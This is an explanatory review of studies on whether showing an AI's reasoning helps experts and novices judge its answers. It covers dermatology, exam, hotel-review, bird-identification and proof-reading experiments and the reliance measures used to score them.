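# How an evaluator's expertise changes what they gain from seeing an AI's reasoning

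## What is shown, who judges it and what it means for expertise to matter

AI systems often give an account of how they reached an answer, such as a few lines of calculation, a short list of reasons, or several paragraphs in which the system tries one approach and drops it for another. This account is the *displayed reasoning*, and the person deciding whether to accept the answer can read it. Researchers in medicine, psychology and computer science have measured whether people judge AI answers better when they can see this reasoning, and the results depend a good deal on who is reading. This matters because people now ask AI systems questions they could not have answered themselves, and then have to decide what to do with the answers.

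In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) asked 623 members of the public to judge whether photographs of skin showed a melanoma (a cancer) or a nevus (an ordinary mole). The AI labelled one harmless mole as melanoma and gave reasons in plain English, including "The shape of one half does not match the other half". The lay readers had just completed a tutorial on the warning signs of melanoma, the first of which is asymmetry. Such a reader looks at the picture, finds some unevenness, and takes the label as confirmed.

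A doctor reading the same line would know that some harmless moles, including this type, look irregular, so uneven halves are weak evidence that a mole is dangerous. (This doctor is hypothetical, because the doctors in the study had a different and harder task.) In *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, an article for MIT News, Zewe quotes the lead author, Orson Xu, on this difference. A clinician arrives with a diagnosis in mind and checks the explanation against their training, while a non-expert uses the explanation to form an opinion. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account of the same research from Xu's department, Columbia DBMI, describes a patient who arrives already convinced by the AI. The doctor then has to work out what is wrong and also talk the patient out of a wrong answer.

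### What appears beside an answer

People use "reasoning" for several kinds of text, which can be illustrated with one problem, finding the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462 (it is 21). A *reasoning trace* is the full text a model produces before its answer. Here it might include a false start at listing factors before the model settles on Euclid's method of repeated division. A *reasoning summary* is a shortened rewrite of the trace. Anthropic's developer guide, *Thinking*, has a sample for this problem, in which 1071 divided by 462 leaves 147, 462 divided by 147 leaves 21, and 147 divided by 21 leaves nothing, so the answer is 21. A *post-hoc explanation* is a justification the model writes after the answer is settled, for instance that 1071 is 21 × 51, 462 is 21 × 22, and 51 and 22 have no common factor. *Decomposed reasoning* splits the work into subquestions that are answered separately,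 such as "What does 1071 leave when you divide it by 462?", in the hope that a person who can't check the whole can still check the pieces.

Which of these a person sees depends on the company. According to DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode*, the Chinese developer's interface returns the trace, usually called the "chain of thought" in technical writing, in a separate field beside the answer. The big American labs withhold theirs. Anthropic doesn't return the raw text for any model up to and including Claude Fable 5.2. Developers can get a summary written by a different model, but on newer models it is off unless they request it. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 also returned no raw trace and gave a summary only on request, according to OpenAI's *Reasoning models* and Google's *Gemini thinking*. However, Google's cloud business also hosts other firms' open models, and it returns the full thinking text of one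 of them, GLM 5.2, according to Google Cloud's Korean-language help page *개방형 모델의 사고 모드*.

All of these settings are for developers, who may show their own users even less than they see themselves. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues, 2026) points out that some users get only a status label such as "planning" or "evaluating". Post-hoc explanations need no setting, since anyone can ask a chatbot why its answer is right. None of these guides lists decomposed reasoning as a display option, so a developer who wants it has to build it.

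Displayed reasoning need not reflect how the model reached its answer. Lack and colleagues cite studies in which the chain of thought did not match the process behind the output. In the case of the mole, the two were separate by design. One model classified the photograph, and a second, GPT-4V, received the photograph and the label with an instruction to explain the label. An unfaithful account can still help someone judge the answer, because a step such as 21 × 51 = 1071 is correct regardless of whether the model used it.

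### Who is judging

Here, an *expert* is someone trained in the domain of the task, and a *novice* is someone who is not. Both terms are relative. A family doctor is an expert compared with a patient but less of one compared with a dermatologist. A *crowdworker* is someone researchers hire online for small tasks, through a site such as Prolific, and may be an expert or a novice.

Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, asked crowdworkers to judge AI answers to mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an entrance exam for India's engineering colleges. They chose high school graduates, who had learned enough to follow an explanation but usually not enough to solve the problem. They reasoned that readers with less schooling would find every explanation "equally opaque", so comparing explanations would measure nothing. These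 participants are novices by the definition above, but a fairly select group of them, and the results may not carry over to people who cannot follow the explanations at all.

Domain knowledge is also easy to confuse with other things that make someone a good judge, such as general ability. Xu and colleagues gave their medical participants a few short puzzles. One asked when a patch of mold covered half a loaf, if it doubles in size every day and covers the whole loaf on day 40 (the answer is day 39). Knowing about skin doesn't help with such puzzles, but being good at them might well help a reader notice that an explanation doesn't support its conclusion.

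Experience with AI is distinct from expertise in a subject. A person who has seen a chatbot invent a reference may read its next explanation more warily, whatever the subject. Palod and colleagues asked how often participants used AI tools, a fair but rough measure of experience. Under "Human-AI Collaboration Experience", Xu and colleagues list a questionnaire that measures agreement with statements such as "The AI system is reliable". Such answers seem to reflect trust more than experience, and two people with the same hours of practice could give opposite ones.

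Another factor is familiarity with the particular question. A physics teacher may be unable to solve a problem that a novice happens to have seen last week. Before each problem, Palod and colleagues asked participants whether they knew the answer immediately, might solve it given more time, or could not solve it.

A doctor and a member of the public are likely to differ in several of these respects at once. If the doctors make better use of an explanation, we cannot tell from the comparison alone which difference was responsible. It helps to record each respect separately, as Xu and colleagues did with medical role and knowledge of skin disease.

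### Scoring higher and gaining more

"Experts do better with displayed reasoning" can mean two things. The table below gives made-up figures for the share of AI answers that people correctly judge as right or wrong.

| | Answer alone | Answer with displayed reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Novices | 55% | 50% |
| Experts | 75% | 85% |

In each column, experts score higher than novices, as expected, because they know the subject. Each row shows the effect of displaying the reasoning, which is a loss of 5 points for novices and a gain of 10 for experts. The difference between those two changes, 10 − (−5) = 15 points, is what people mean when they call expertise a *moderator*, a variable that changes the size or direction of another variable's effect. If the bottom right cell were 70%, there would be no moderation, because both groups would lose 5 points from seeing the reasoning, although experts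 would still beat novices by 20. Someone deciding whether to show the same text to everybody needs to know about the 15-point difference and can mostly ignore the 20-point gap between experts and novices.

The study by Palod and colleagues may contain a real case of a trace helping some evaluators and hurting others, though the evaluators differed in familiarity rather than expertise. Among people who said they could not solve a problem, 46.7% of judgments were correct with the answer alone and 58.9% with the full trace. Among people who said they knew the answer at once, accuracy fell from 80.0% with the answer alone to 63.6% with the trace. But each group had only 25 people, with eight problems each, and few of them said they knew an answer at once. The 63.6% could be seven correct judgments out of eleven. With so few judgments, the pattern is little more than a reason to repeat the comparison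 with more people.

Comparing how much experts and non-experts gain can mislead if the two groups did different tasks. In the dermatology experiment, the public chose between two labels while the doctors typed in their own diagnoses, so their gains are not comparable. Xu and colleagues therefore recruited 320 medical students to do the doctors' task. The comparison can also mislead if experts have little room to improve. Experts who already judge 95% of answers correctly cannot gain more than 5 percentage points, however good the explanation.

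### Accepting too much and accepting too little

Accuracy also combines two kinds of mistake. *Over-reliance* is accepting AI advice that is wrong, as the lay reader does with the mole. *Under-reliance* is rejecting AI advice that is right, as a doctor might do with a correct diagnosis because its explanation is clumsily written.

How much accuracy suffers from accepting wrong answers or rejecting right ones depends on how often the AI is right, which researchers set in an experiment. Suppose displayed reasoning makes people 10 points more likely to accept any answer, right or wrong. Xu and colleagues arranged for the AI to be right on 10 of the 12 pictures that each member of the public saw, so accuracy would rise by 10 × 10/12 − 10 × 2/12, or nearly 7 points. Palod and colleagues had the AI right on half the problems, so the same change in behaviour would leave accuracy unchanged. In neither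 case would people be better at telling right answers from wrong ones, which is why researchers have developed measures that count the two mistakes separately.

*Automation bias* is the habit of using a machine's output in place of one's own looking and thinking. It is one cause of over-reliance, but people can also over-rely on an AI while thinking for themselves, as when a reader studies the mole, weighs the remark about its two halves and still accepts the AI's wrong answer.

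Both readers give the same answer, so the answer alone doesn't distinguish them. Xu and colleagues also use the term "AI deference", meaning a propensity to follow the AI whether or not it is accurate. They counted participants as deferential if they were wrong every time the AI was wrong. In the public's version of the task, the AI was wrong about two pictures, so someone who ignored it and tossed a coin would be counted as deferential a quarter of the time.

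### Checking or persuasion

There are two rival views of what displayed reasoning does for people who lack expertise. One is that it lets them check answers to problems they could not have solved. Many adults have forgotten how to find a greatest common divisor, but anyone with a calculator can confirm that 21 × 51 is 1071. If people use displayed reasoning this way, they should accept more right answers and fewer wrong ones. But that requires errors to be visible in the text, at a step the reader can judge. In the mole example, the lay reader could check the remark about shape but not the faulty step from an uneven shape to cancer, because judging that step takes knowledge of what harmless moles can look like.

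The other answer is that displayed reasoning persuades people whatever its quality, so they accept more right answers and more wrong ones. Lack and colleagues suggest how this could happen. Text such as "First, I identify the relevant variables" resembles a person thinking a problem through, so readers come to see the system as something that could make a judgment for them. If they also believe it knows more than they do, they let it. Lack and colleagues argue for this explanation but do not test it in an experiment, and they add that the form of the text does not by itself make people defer. They also draw a comparison with a washing machine that predicts when it will finish. Its owner soon learns how far to trust the prediction by seeing whether the machine stops on time, while someone who asks a chatbot about a mole may wait a long time for such clear feedback.

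Palod and colleagues concluded from their study that traces and post-hoc explanations persuade people to accept more answers, whether or not the answers are correct. Their figures only partly support that conclusion. People who saw the answer alone accepted 60.4% of the right answers and 54.2% of the wrong ones. A post-hoc explanation arguing for the answer raised both figures, to 74.0% and 58.0%, much as the persuasion account predicts. The full trace raised acceptance of right answers to 75.0% but left acceptance of wrong ones almost unchanged at 54.0%. Persuasion regardless of correctness should have raised acceptance of wrong answers too, and effective checking should have lowered it. The results came closest to effective checking when a post-hoc explanation gave arguments both for and against the answer, with people accepting 67.7% of the right answers and 46.9% of the wrong ones.

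Each of these percentages rests on about a hundred judgments, so the difference between any two has a standard error of around 7 points. The rise of about 14 points in accepted right answers is roughly twice that. The shifts on wrong answers, which would decide between the two accounts, are all within or close to the range expected from chance.

Both accounts could also be true of different readers. Someone who can follow a trace might use it as a list of things to check, while someone who cannot might see the same trace as a sign of competence. A study that averaged over both groups could then find no effect, even if the first group caught errors and the second trusted the text without checking it.

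## Measuring whether experts and novices rely on AI reasoning appropriately

To tell whether displayed reasoning helps people check answers or merely persuades them, researchers need to know what each person would have answered without the AI. *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024) points out that someone who ends up with the same wrong answer as the AI may have believed it all along. Some experiments therefore ask for an answer first, then show the AI's answer with or without an explanation, and let the person revise.

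### Counting changes of mind

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, built two measures on this procedure, relative AI reliance (RAIR) and relative self-reliance (RSR):

RAIR = (cases where the person was first wrong, the AI was right and the person switched to the AI's answer) ÷ (all cases where the person was first wrong and the AI was right)

RSR = (cases where the person was first right, the AI was wrong and the person kept their own answer) ÷ (all cases where the person was first right and the AI was wrong)

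RAIR and RSR both run from 0 to 1, and 1 is best. Someone who always follows the AI has a RAIR of 1 and an RSR of 0, and someone who always ignores it has the reverse, so neither measures appropriate reliance by itself.

RAIR and RSR leave out every case where the person and the AI agreed from the start, because nobody can tell whether the person was then relying on the AI or on themselves. As a result, an explanation could make someone surer of a mistake they share with the AI without changing either measure. Other schemes classify these cases, but in different ways. If the person and the AI are both wrong at first and the person then finds the right answer, this counts as appropriate reliance under one scheme and "beneficial under-reliance" under another. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of such schemes, found limited research on whether they are valid across domains.

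Schemmer and colleagues tested their measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Each person saw 16 reviews, and the AI was wrong on half of them. One group saw only the AI's verdict, and the other also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced it. RAIR was 29.6% without the highlighting and 38.9% with it, while RSR was 71.9% without it and 69.5% with it. They argue that the highlighting did more than make people accept more advice, because that alone would also have lowered RSR significantly. This argument is weak because the gain in RAIR exceeds the loss in RSR by only about 7 points, and that difference has a standard error of roughly 6, given that each of the four figures has a standard error of about 3.

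Asking for an answer first also changes the task. Schemmer and colleagues acknowledge that people may cling to an answer once they have given it, which could explain the low RAIR. This might affect novices more than experts, because a doctor looking at a mole would form a diagnosis anyway, while a layperson might not commit to one unless asked.

When an experiment didn't record people's answers before they saw the AI's advice, *Beyond AI advice* (2026) estimates how often the advice changed their answers by comparing them with a control group who got no advice. Suppose 60% of the control group choose the right answer, compared with 90% of the people whom the AI advised correctly. The advice raised accuracy by 30 percentage points out of a possible 40, so the estimated rate of accepting correct advice is 75%. This is an average for the group and doesn't identify which people changed their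 minds.

### The same explanation with two different AIs

An invented example shows why researchers use these measures instead of just counting right answers. Novices answer 100 yes-or-no questions. Alone, they get 60% right, both on questions the AI gets right and on those it gets wrong. They keep their answer when the AI agrees with it. When they see only the AI's answer, their RAIR is 0.75 and their RSR is 0.25. When they also see an explanation, RAIR rises to 0.90 and RSR falls to 0.10.

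Suppose the AI is right on 80 questions. The novices and the AI are then both right on 48 questions, only the AI is right on 32, only the novices are right on 12, and both are wrong on 8. Final accuracy is:

- without the explanation, 48 + 0.75 × 32 + 0.25 × 12 = 75
- with the explanation, 48 + 0.90 × 32 + 0.10 × 12 = 78

Now suppose the AI is right on only 50 questions. Both are right on 30, only the AI is right on 20, and only the novices are right on 30. Final accuracy is:

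- without the explanation, 30 + 0.75 × 20 + 0.25 × 30 = 52.5
- with the explanation, 30 + 0.90 × 20 + 0.10 × 30 = 51

In this example, when novices disagreed with the AI, they accepted 75% of its right answers and 75% of its wrong ones before the explanation, and 90% of each after it. The explanation didn't help them judge which answers were right, but it raised their accuracy with the better AI and lowered it with the worse one, even though they treated advice the same way with both AIs. Overall accuracy alone therefore cannot show whether an explanation helped people judge.

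In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the AI gave one combined piece of advice, and by 3.8 points when it split the advice up. But the study found no difference between how explanations affected people's likelihood of following right advice and how they affected their likelihood of following wrong advice. In one comparison, people overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The paper warns against taking the overall gain as evidence that people got better at telling right advice from wrong.

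### Separating discrimination from acceptance bias

Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study how observers pick out faint signals, provides separate numbers for *discrimination* (how well people tell right AI answers from wrong ones) and *acceptance bias* (how ready they are to accept either). It starts from the hit rate H, here the share of right AI answers that a person accepts, and the false-alarm rate FA, the share of wrong ones they accept. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026), a paper about when language models act, gives the standard formulas:

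d′ = z(H) − z(FA)

c = −½ × (z(H) + z(FA))

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) = 0, z(0.75) = 0.67 and z(0.9) = 1.28. Discrimination, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is 0 when people accept wrong answers as often as right ones. Acceptance bias, c, is negative when people lean towards accepting and positive when they lean towards rejecting.

*Beyond AI advice* counts hits and false alarms only where the person and the AI disagreed. For yes-or-no questions, the hit rate H then equals RAIR, and the false-alarm rate FA equals 1 − RSR. The invented novices have a d′ of 0.67 − 0.67 = 0 without the explanation and 1.28 − 1.28 = 0 with it, while c moves from −0.67 to −1.28, so the explanation changed only how readily they accepted the AI's answers. In the hotel-review experiment, d′ is 0.04 without highlighting and 0.23 with it. In the entrance-exam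 experiment by Palod and colleagues, where the rates cover all answers, d′ is 0.16 with the answer alone and 0.57 with the full trace.

People's acceptance bias can change even when their accuracy doesn't. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) reports similar overall accuracy across different designs of AI assistance, but people who received a recommendation needed less evidence before they decided.

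The formulas assume that the evidence for right answers and for wrong ones is equally spread out. They also fail when someone accepts all or none of the answers of one kind, because z(1) and z(0) are infinite. A common correction is to add 0.5 to the number of acceptances and 1 to the number of cases. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) uses it in a study where people tried to tell AI teammates from human ones. With this correction, someone who accepted three right answers out of three gets a hit rate of 3.5 ÷ 4, or 87.5%. With so few cases, the resulting d′ depends heavily on the correction.

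Palod and colleagues use another measure, *false trust*:

False trust = (accepted answers that are wrong) ÷ (all accepted answers)

A patient might care about false trust, since it is the chance that an answer they have accepted is wrong. But someone can score well on it by accepting almost nothing, as Palod and colleagues note. It also depends heavily on the AI. The invented novices' false trust is about 19% with the better AI and 49% with the worse one. The table shows all these measures for them.

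| | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| RAIR | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| RSR | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| d′ | 0 | 0 |
| c | −0.67 | −1.28 |
| Final accuracy, AI right 80% of the time | 75% | 78% |
| Final accuracy, AI right 50% of the time | 52.5% | 51% |
| False trust, AI right 80% of the time | 19.1% | 19.7% |
| False trust, AI right 50% of the time | 48.6% | 49.5% |

In the entrance-exam experiment, false trust was highest, at 47.3%, among people who saw only the answer. It was 41.9% with the full trace and 43.9% with a one-sided post-hoc explanation. These figures contradict the claim in the paper's introduction that traces and post-hoc explanations significantly increased false trust over the answer-only baseline. Both instead increased the share of answers people accepted.

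### The best score available

With the AI that is right 80% of the time, the hypothetical novices who see no explanation seem to over-rely on it, because they accept three quarters of the wrong advice they could have resisted. They also seem to under-rely on it, because they score 75 and would have scored 80 by accepting all its advice.

In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) see contradictions like this as a reason not to define appropriate reliance as accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice. People have to decide before they know which advice is right. Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues describe a similar view from Fok and Weld, who think it is acceptable to follow a model that outperforms people even though some of its answers are wrong.

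Guo and colleagues compare a person's score with what an ideal decision-maker could achieve by choosing between the person's first answer and the AI's. They calculate three reference scores:

- The *rational baseline* is the better of always following the AI and always following the person. It is 80 in the example.
- The *rational benchmark* is the score from making the best choice case by case. If the questions contain enough information to choose perfectly, it is 92, since the novices and the AI are both wrong on the other 8.
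- The *mis-reliant rational benchmark* is the best possible score for someone who follows the AI in the same share of disagreements as the real person did.

Without the explanation, the novices follow the AI in 33 of their 44 disagreements. An ideal chooser who had to accept 33 times would take all 32 right answers and a single wrong one, and would score 91. The novices' shortfall of 17 points from the benchmark therefore splits into 1 point of *reliance loss*, from following the AI too often, and 16 points of *discrimination loss*, from following it on the wrong questions. (Guo and colleagues then divide each loss by the gap between benchmark and baseline, which is 12 points here.)

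With the explanation, the novices follow the AI in about 40 of the 44 disagreements, and the same arithmetic gives 7.6 points of reliance loss and 6.4 of discrimination loss. Discrimination loss has more than halved even though d′ is still 0, because people who accept nearly every answer have few chances to choose wrongly which ones to accept. A smaller discrimination loss therefore doesn't prove that people have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

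Splitting the losses by cause can still change how we read an experiment. Bansal and colleagues had people answer questions from an American law school admission test with AI help, and suspected that explanations had made them over-rely on the AI. When Guo and colleagues reanalysed the data, they found that people did follow the AI too often but lost few points by it, and that most of the loss came from following it on the wrong questions. They also looked at Lai and Tan's experiment on fake hotel reviews. The AI there was so much better than the participants that even choosing ideally between its answers and theirs would have improved very little on the AI alone, so no explanation could have helped people and AI together do much better than that.

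Guo and colleagues use the same benchmark with or without an explanation because they treat explanations as adding no information to the case and the AI's answer. An ideal decision-maker would already have extracted everything useful from those two, so on this view explanations can help only because real people fall short of the ideal. This may not hold for reasoning traces. A trace that includes expressions of doubt or a change of answer might provide information about the final answer's reliability that the case and the answer alone do not.

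Researchers can also ask people how confident they are. *Calibration* is how closely that confidence matches how often they are right, and a simple way to measure it is to subtract accuracy from average confidence. Novices who say they are 78% sure of every answer and get 78% right are perfectly calibrated by this measure, even though they can't tell which answers are wrong. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Zhang and colleagues in which showing people the AI's confidence improved the calibration of their trust but didn't make their decisions more accurate.

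### Why experts and novices are hard to compare

RAIR and RSR are calculated from different cases for different people. Suppose experts answer the same 100 questions and get 90 right alone, while the AI gets 80 right. Only 8 cases count towards the experts' RAIR, compared with 32 for the novices. The experts got those 8 questions wrong, so the questions are probably hard, and the AI's explanations for them may be hard to check. If experts switch to the AI's answer on 4 of their 8 cases and novices on 24 of their 32, the experts aren't necessarily more stubborn. Real experiments have even fewer cases. In the hotel-review study, each person's RAIR was based on about four reviews.

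Pooling everyone's cases adds another distortion. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (Casolin, Salim and Newell, 2024) illustrates it with two people and an AI that is always right. Each person initially gets one question wrong. Person A keeps the wrong answer and person B switches to the AI's, so pooled RAIR is 1 out of 2, or 50%. If B had got two questions wrong and switched both times, pooled RAIR would be 2 out of 3, or 67%, although neither person treats advice any differently. Weaker participants therefore count for more in pooled RAIR, and stronger ones in pooled RSR.

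Casolin and colleagues avoid this by calculating the measures for each person and then averaging them. When a person has no relevant cases, the calculation is 0 ÷ 0, and the researchers enter 50% instead. An expert who, working alone, correctly answered every question the AI got right would therefore receive a RAIR of 50% without ever having had a reason to switch.

Accuracy has its own problem, a floor effect. People who start near zero, as primary care doctors did in the dermatology experiment, cannot lose much accuracy by following bad advice. Suppose that, on 100 questions, novices alone get 4% right, experts alone get 80%, and the AI gets half. On the 50 questions the AI gets wrong, the novices alone would get 2 right and the experts 40. If an explanation persuaded everyone to accept all the AI's answers, both groups would lose all of those right answers, so the experts' accuracy would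 fall much further even though the explanation was equally persuasive to both. RSR corrects for this by dividing by the number of right answers people could have given up, but that number is only 2 for the novices, so their result would be very unstable. Accuracy also does not measure the change when a novice goes from having no idea to firmly believing something false.

Researchers can give the same people familiar and unfamiliar material, or give everyone one task and sort them by how well they do it without AI help. Both designs avoid comparing groups that did different tasks, as the public and the doctors did in the dermatology experiment.

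*Explaining Classifications to Non-Experts* (Ford and Keane, 2022) tested the same people on familiar and unfamiliar material, so differences in general ability or experience with AI cannot explain the results. The 96 participants, all native English speakers, saw handwritten digits that a neural network had classified. Half were Arabic numerals, which participants had read since childhood, and half were in Kannada, a script from the Indian state of Karnataka. Participants saw a printed version of each numeral before they began, and each digit came with three similar images from the network's training data as an explanation. Ford and Keane matched the two sets for visual similarity and included 12 right classifications and 9 wrong ones in each.

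People recognised nearly 100% of the correct classifications as correct for familiar digits and 90% for unfamiliar ones. They spotted 77% of the errors with familiar digits but only 43% with unfamiliar ones. If every missed error counts as accepted, d′ is about 3.4 for familiar digits and 1.1 for unfamiliar ones. They spent about 15 seconds on each error in both scripts, so they were not rushing through the unfamiliar ones. Ford and Keane suggest that people who don't know a script can't tell how much a numeral can vary before it becomes a different one. Lay readers who mistake an uneven mole for a cancer have a similar problem.

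However, every participant saw the explanatory examples, so the experiment shows that people judge better when they know the material, but not whether they gain more from an explanation. Ford and Keane conclude that the examples did not help people find errors in the unfamiliar script, but they cannot know this without a group that saw no examples. They describe an earlier experiment, with familiar digits only, that had such a group. People who saw the examples still recognised the network's errors as errors, but rated them as less wrong than people who saw no examples did.

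Casolin and colleagues asked 274 people to identify the birds in 12 photographs with the help of reference pictures, then showed them an AI's answers, 7 of which were right. One group saw only the answers, without explanations. Others also saw highlighting on the parts of the photograph that influenced the AI's answer, two similar photographs from its training data, or those two photographs with highlighting.

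| | First accuracy | Final accuracy | RAIR | RSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 59.7% | 66.9% | 41.1% | 88.8% |
| Highlighting | 61.4% | 65.5% | 33.1% | 83.7% |
| Similar photographs | 58.1% | 65.4% | 49.0% | 79.3% |
| Photographs with highlighting | 57.8% | 63.4% | 50.4% | 72.7% |

Final accuracy hardly differed between the groups, so measuring accuracy alone would have missed most of the differences in how they relied on the AI. People who saw similar photographs, with or without highlighting, kept their own right answers less often than people who saw only the AI's answer, which lowered their RSR (the 95% confidence interval for the drop is 1.0 to 24.6 points). They also seemed to accept more right advice, although the difference was clear only for the group that saw highlighting.

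Casolin and colleagues then split participants by whether their first answers were at least as accurate as the AI's (7 or more of the 12 correct). The weaker group improved with the AI's help in all four conditions, which they attributed to the AI knowing more than the participants, not to the explanations. The stronger group improved detectably only when they saw no explanation, and even that evidence was weak. The difference in reliance between similar photographs and highlighting appeared only in the stronger group, and the evidence for it was again weak. An effect detected in only one group may still be the same size in both, so this is at best a hint that ability is a moderator.

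The split is also flawed because it used participants' first answers both to sort them into groups and as the baseline for measuring their improvement. Someone of average skill who guesses badly on a few photographs ends up in the weaker group, with more mistakes for the AI to correct. A separate test of bird knowledge beforehand would have avoided this. It might also have brought in some real experts, since Casolin and colleagues did not expect any of their participants, mostly students and crowdworkers, to know much about birds.

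## Checking mathematical reasoning step by step, from students to mathematicians

Experts and novices are easier to compare in mathematics because a first-year student and a professor can read the same proof, and a single counterexample is enough to show that a line is false. A written proof should also contain everything a reader needs to judge it. Displayed reasoning should therefore be more likely to help people check answers in mathematics than in other fields.

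### What checking a proof involves

Proofs often omit the reason that connects one line to the next when the author thinks readers can guess it. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, call this reason a *warrant*. A reader has to understand what each line claims, notice whether it needs a warrant, work out what the warrant is, and decide whether it holds. Finally, the reader has to decide whether the lines together prove the theorem.

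One of the false proofs that Inglis and Alcock used concerns primes that leave remainder 1 when divided by 4, such as 5, 13 and 17. The theorem states that there are infinitely many of them. In slightly shortened form, the proof goes:

1. Suppose there are only finitely many such primes.
2. Then we can list them: p₁, p₂, …, pₙ.
3. Let a = p₁p₂…pₙ + 4.
4. Dividing a by 4 leaves remainder 1.
5. Any number that leaves remainder 1 has a prime factor that leaves remainder 1.
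6. Each prime on the list divides p₁p₂…pₙ but does not divide 4.
7. So no prime on the list divides a.
8. So a leaves remainder 1, yet has no prime factor that leaves remainder 1.
9. This is a contradiction.

The proof gives no reason for line 4 or line 5. Line 4 is true because multiplying numbers that each leave remainder 1 gives another number that leaves remainder 1, and adding 4 doesn't change the remainder. Line 5 is false, since 9 leaves remainder 1 but its only prime factor, 3, leaves remainder 3. A reader could get this counterexample from the proof. If 5 were the only prime on the list, line 3 would give a = 5 + 4 = 9, and there would be no contradiction.

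Two things make the error easy to miss. The theorem is true, so a reader who looks it up will find nothing wrong. Line 5 also resembles the true statement that any number that leaves remainder 3 has a prime factor that does too. Someone who half remembers that fact may accept the line.

Another of the false proofs has a different kind of error. It is meant to show that if 3 divides n², then 3 divides n, but it sets n = 3m almost at once and calculates that n² = 9m² = 3(3m²). The algebra is correct, so someone who checks only the algebra will find no mistake, but it proves the converse, that if 3 divides n, then 3 divides n².

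### Where students and mathematicians look

Inglis and Alcock showed six short proofs to 18 first-year mathematics students and 12 research mathematicians at Loughborough University, and recorded their eye movements. The students had all taken two semesters of proof-based calculus and linear algebra.

| Proof | Students who accepted it | Mathematicians who accepted it |
|---|---|---|
| Primes with remainder 1 (clear mistake) | 8 of 18 | 0 of 12 |
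| Proof of the converse (clear mistake) | 11 of 18 | 0 of 12 |
| Muddled proof about multiples of 3 (clear mistake) | 9 of 18 | 0 of 12 |
| Proof by contradiction, which earlier researchers considered sound | 11 of 18 | 7 of 12 |
| Very short proof about multiples of 3 (debatable) | 4 of 18 | 5 of 12 |
| Proof that the integral of 1/x is ln(x) (debatable) | 11 of 18 | 6 of 12 |

Students accepted 52% of the proofs with clear mistakes, and mathematicians accepted none. But the two groups accepted the supposedly sound proof about equally often, at 61% and 58%, so the mathematicians were better only at rejecting bad proofs. Some who rejected the sound proof disliked its presentation, and one complained that its parts were in the wrong order. On the integral, one mathematician objected that the argument depends on how the author defines logarithms and exponentials. Inglis and Alcock therefore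 declined to mark anyone's answers as correct. Studies that treat a single expert's verdict as the truth will probably contain some error from such disagreements.

The mathematicians didn't read for significantly longer than the students. Both groups spent about six minutes in total on the formulas, which was 55% of the students' reading time and 45% of the mathematicians'. The mathematicians spent more time on the words, which carry most of the logic. They also moved their eyes between lines about 79 times per proof, compared with 53 for students, and most of the extra movements were between neighbouring lines. In the proof about primes, a student might work through the formula in line 3, while a mathematician might go back and forth between lines 4 and 5, looking for a reason to believe line 5.

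To test this idea, Inglis and Alcock counted how often people reading that proof went back to the previous line and then returned. Mathematicians did so 14.9 more times at places that needed a warrant than at those that did not, compared with 5.0 more times for students. However, these seem to be total counts, and six of the eight steps between lines needed a warrant, so a person who looked back more often at every step would also show a larger difference. The study is therefore weaker evidence that mathematicians look back in the right places than that they look back more often.

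Experts are not very good at describing what they do. Some mathematicians told an earlier researcher that they skim a proof before reading it closely. But in the eye-tracking study, mathematicians took on average half their reading time to reach the last line, and one who said she usually scans first had not done so. *Watching mathematicians read mathematics* found no skimming of research papers either. *Reading proofs for validation and comprehension* (Panse, Alcock and Inglis, 2018) found that people read in nearly the same way whether they were checking a proof or trying to understand it. Anyone designing a display to help novices read like experts should probably observe how experts read instead of relying on their descriptions.

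The students who accepted the proof about primes surely knew that 9 is 3 × 3, so they could have refuted line 5, but they apparently didn't think of trying a number. In *Mathematics Graduate Training in the Age of AI*, Glickenstein (2026) describes a study in which faculty mathematicians made up examples and checked their own understanding as they read more often than students did. He argues that greater knowledge of the subject does not fully explain the difference.

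If part of the skill is habit, people can learn it. *Mathematical Proofs 101* (van Bommel, 2018) reviews an experiment in which Hodds, Alcock and Inglis taught students to explain each line of a proof to themselves using earlier lines or things they already knew. The students then did better on a comprehension test without spending significantly longer reading. The experiment tested understanding of correct proofs, and catching errors may be harder to teach. In another course van Bommel describes, students reviewed each other's work and judged 38% of 52 flawed proofs to be correct.

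### Exam answers that readers could not work out themselves

These studies compare readers but always show them the reasoning. The entrance-exam experiment by Palod and colleagues also varied what people saw. Five groups of 25 high school graduates each saw the answer alone or with the full trace, a summary of the trace, or one of two post-hoc explanations. DeepSeek R1 produced the answers, and participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgment. The table includes d′ and c, calculated from the acceptance rates. A negative c means people leaned towards accepting.

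| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer alone | 60.4% | 54.2% | 0.16 | −0.18 |
| Full trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 0.57 | −0.39 |
| Summary of the trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 0.39 | −0.22 |
| Explanation for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 0.44 | −0.42 |
| Explanation for and against | 67.7% | 46.9% | 0.54 | −0.19 |

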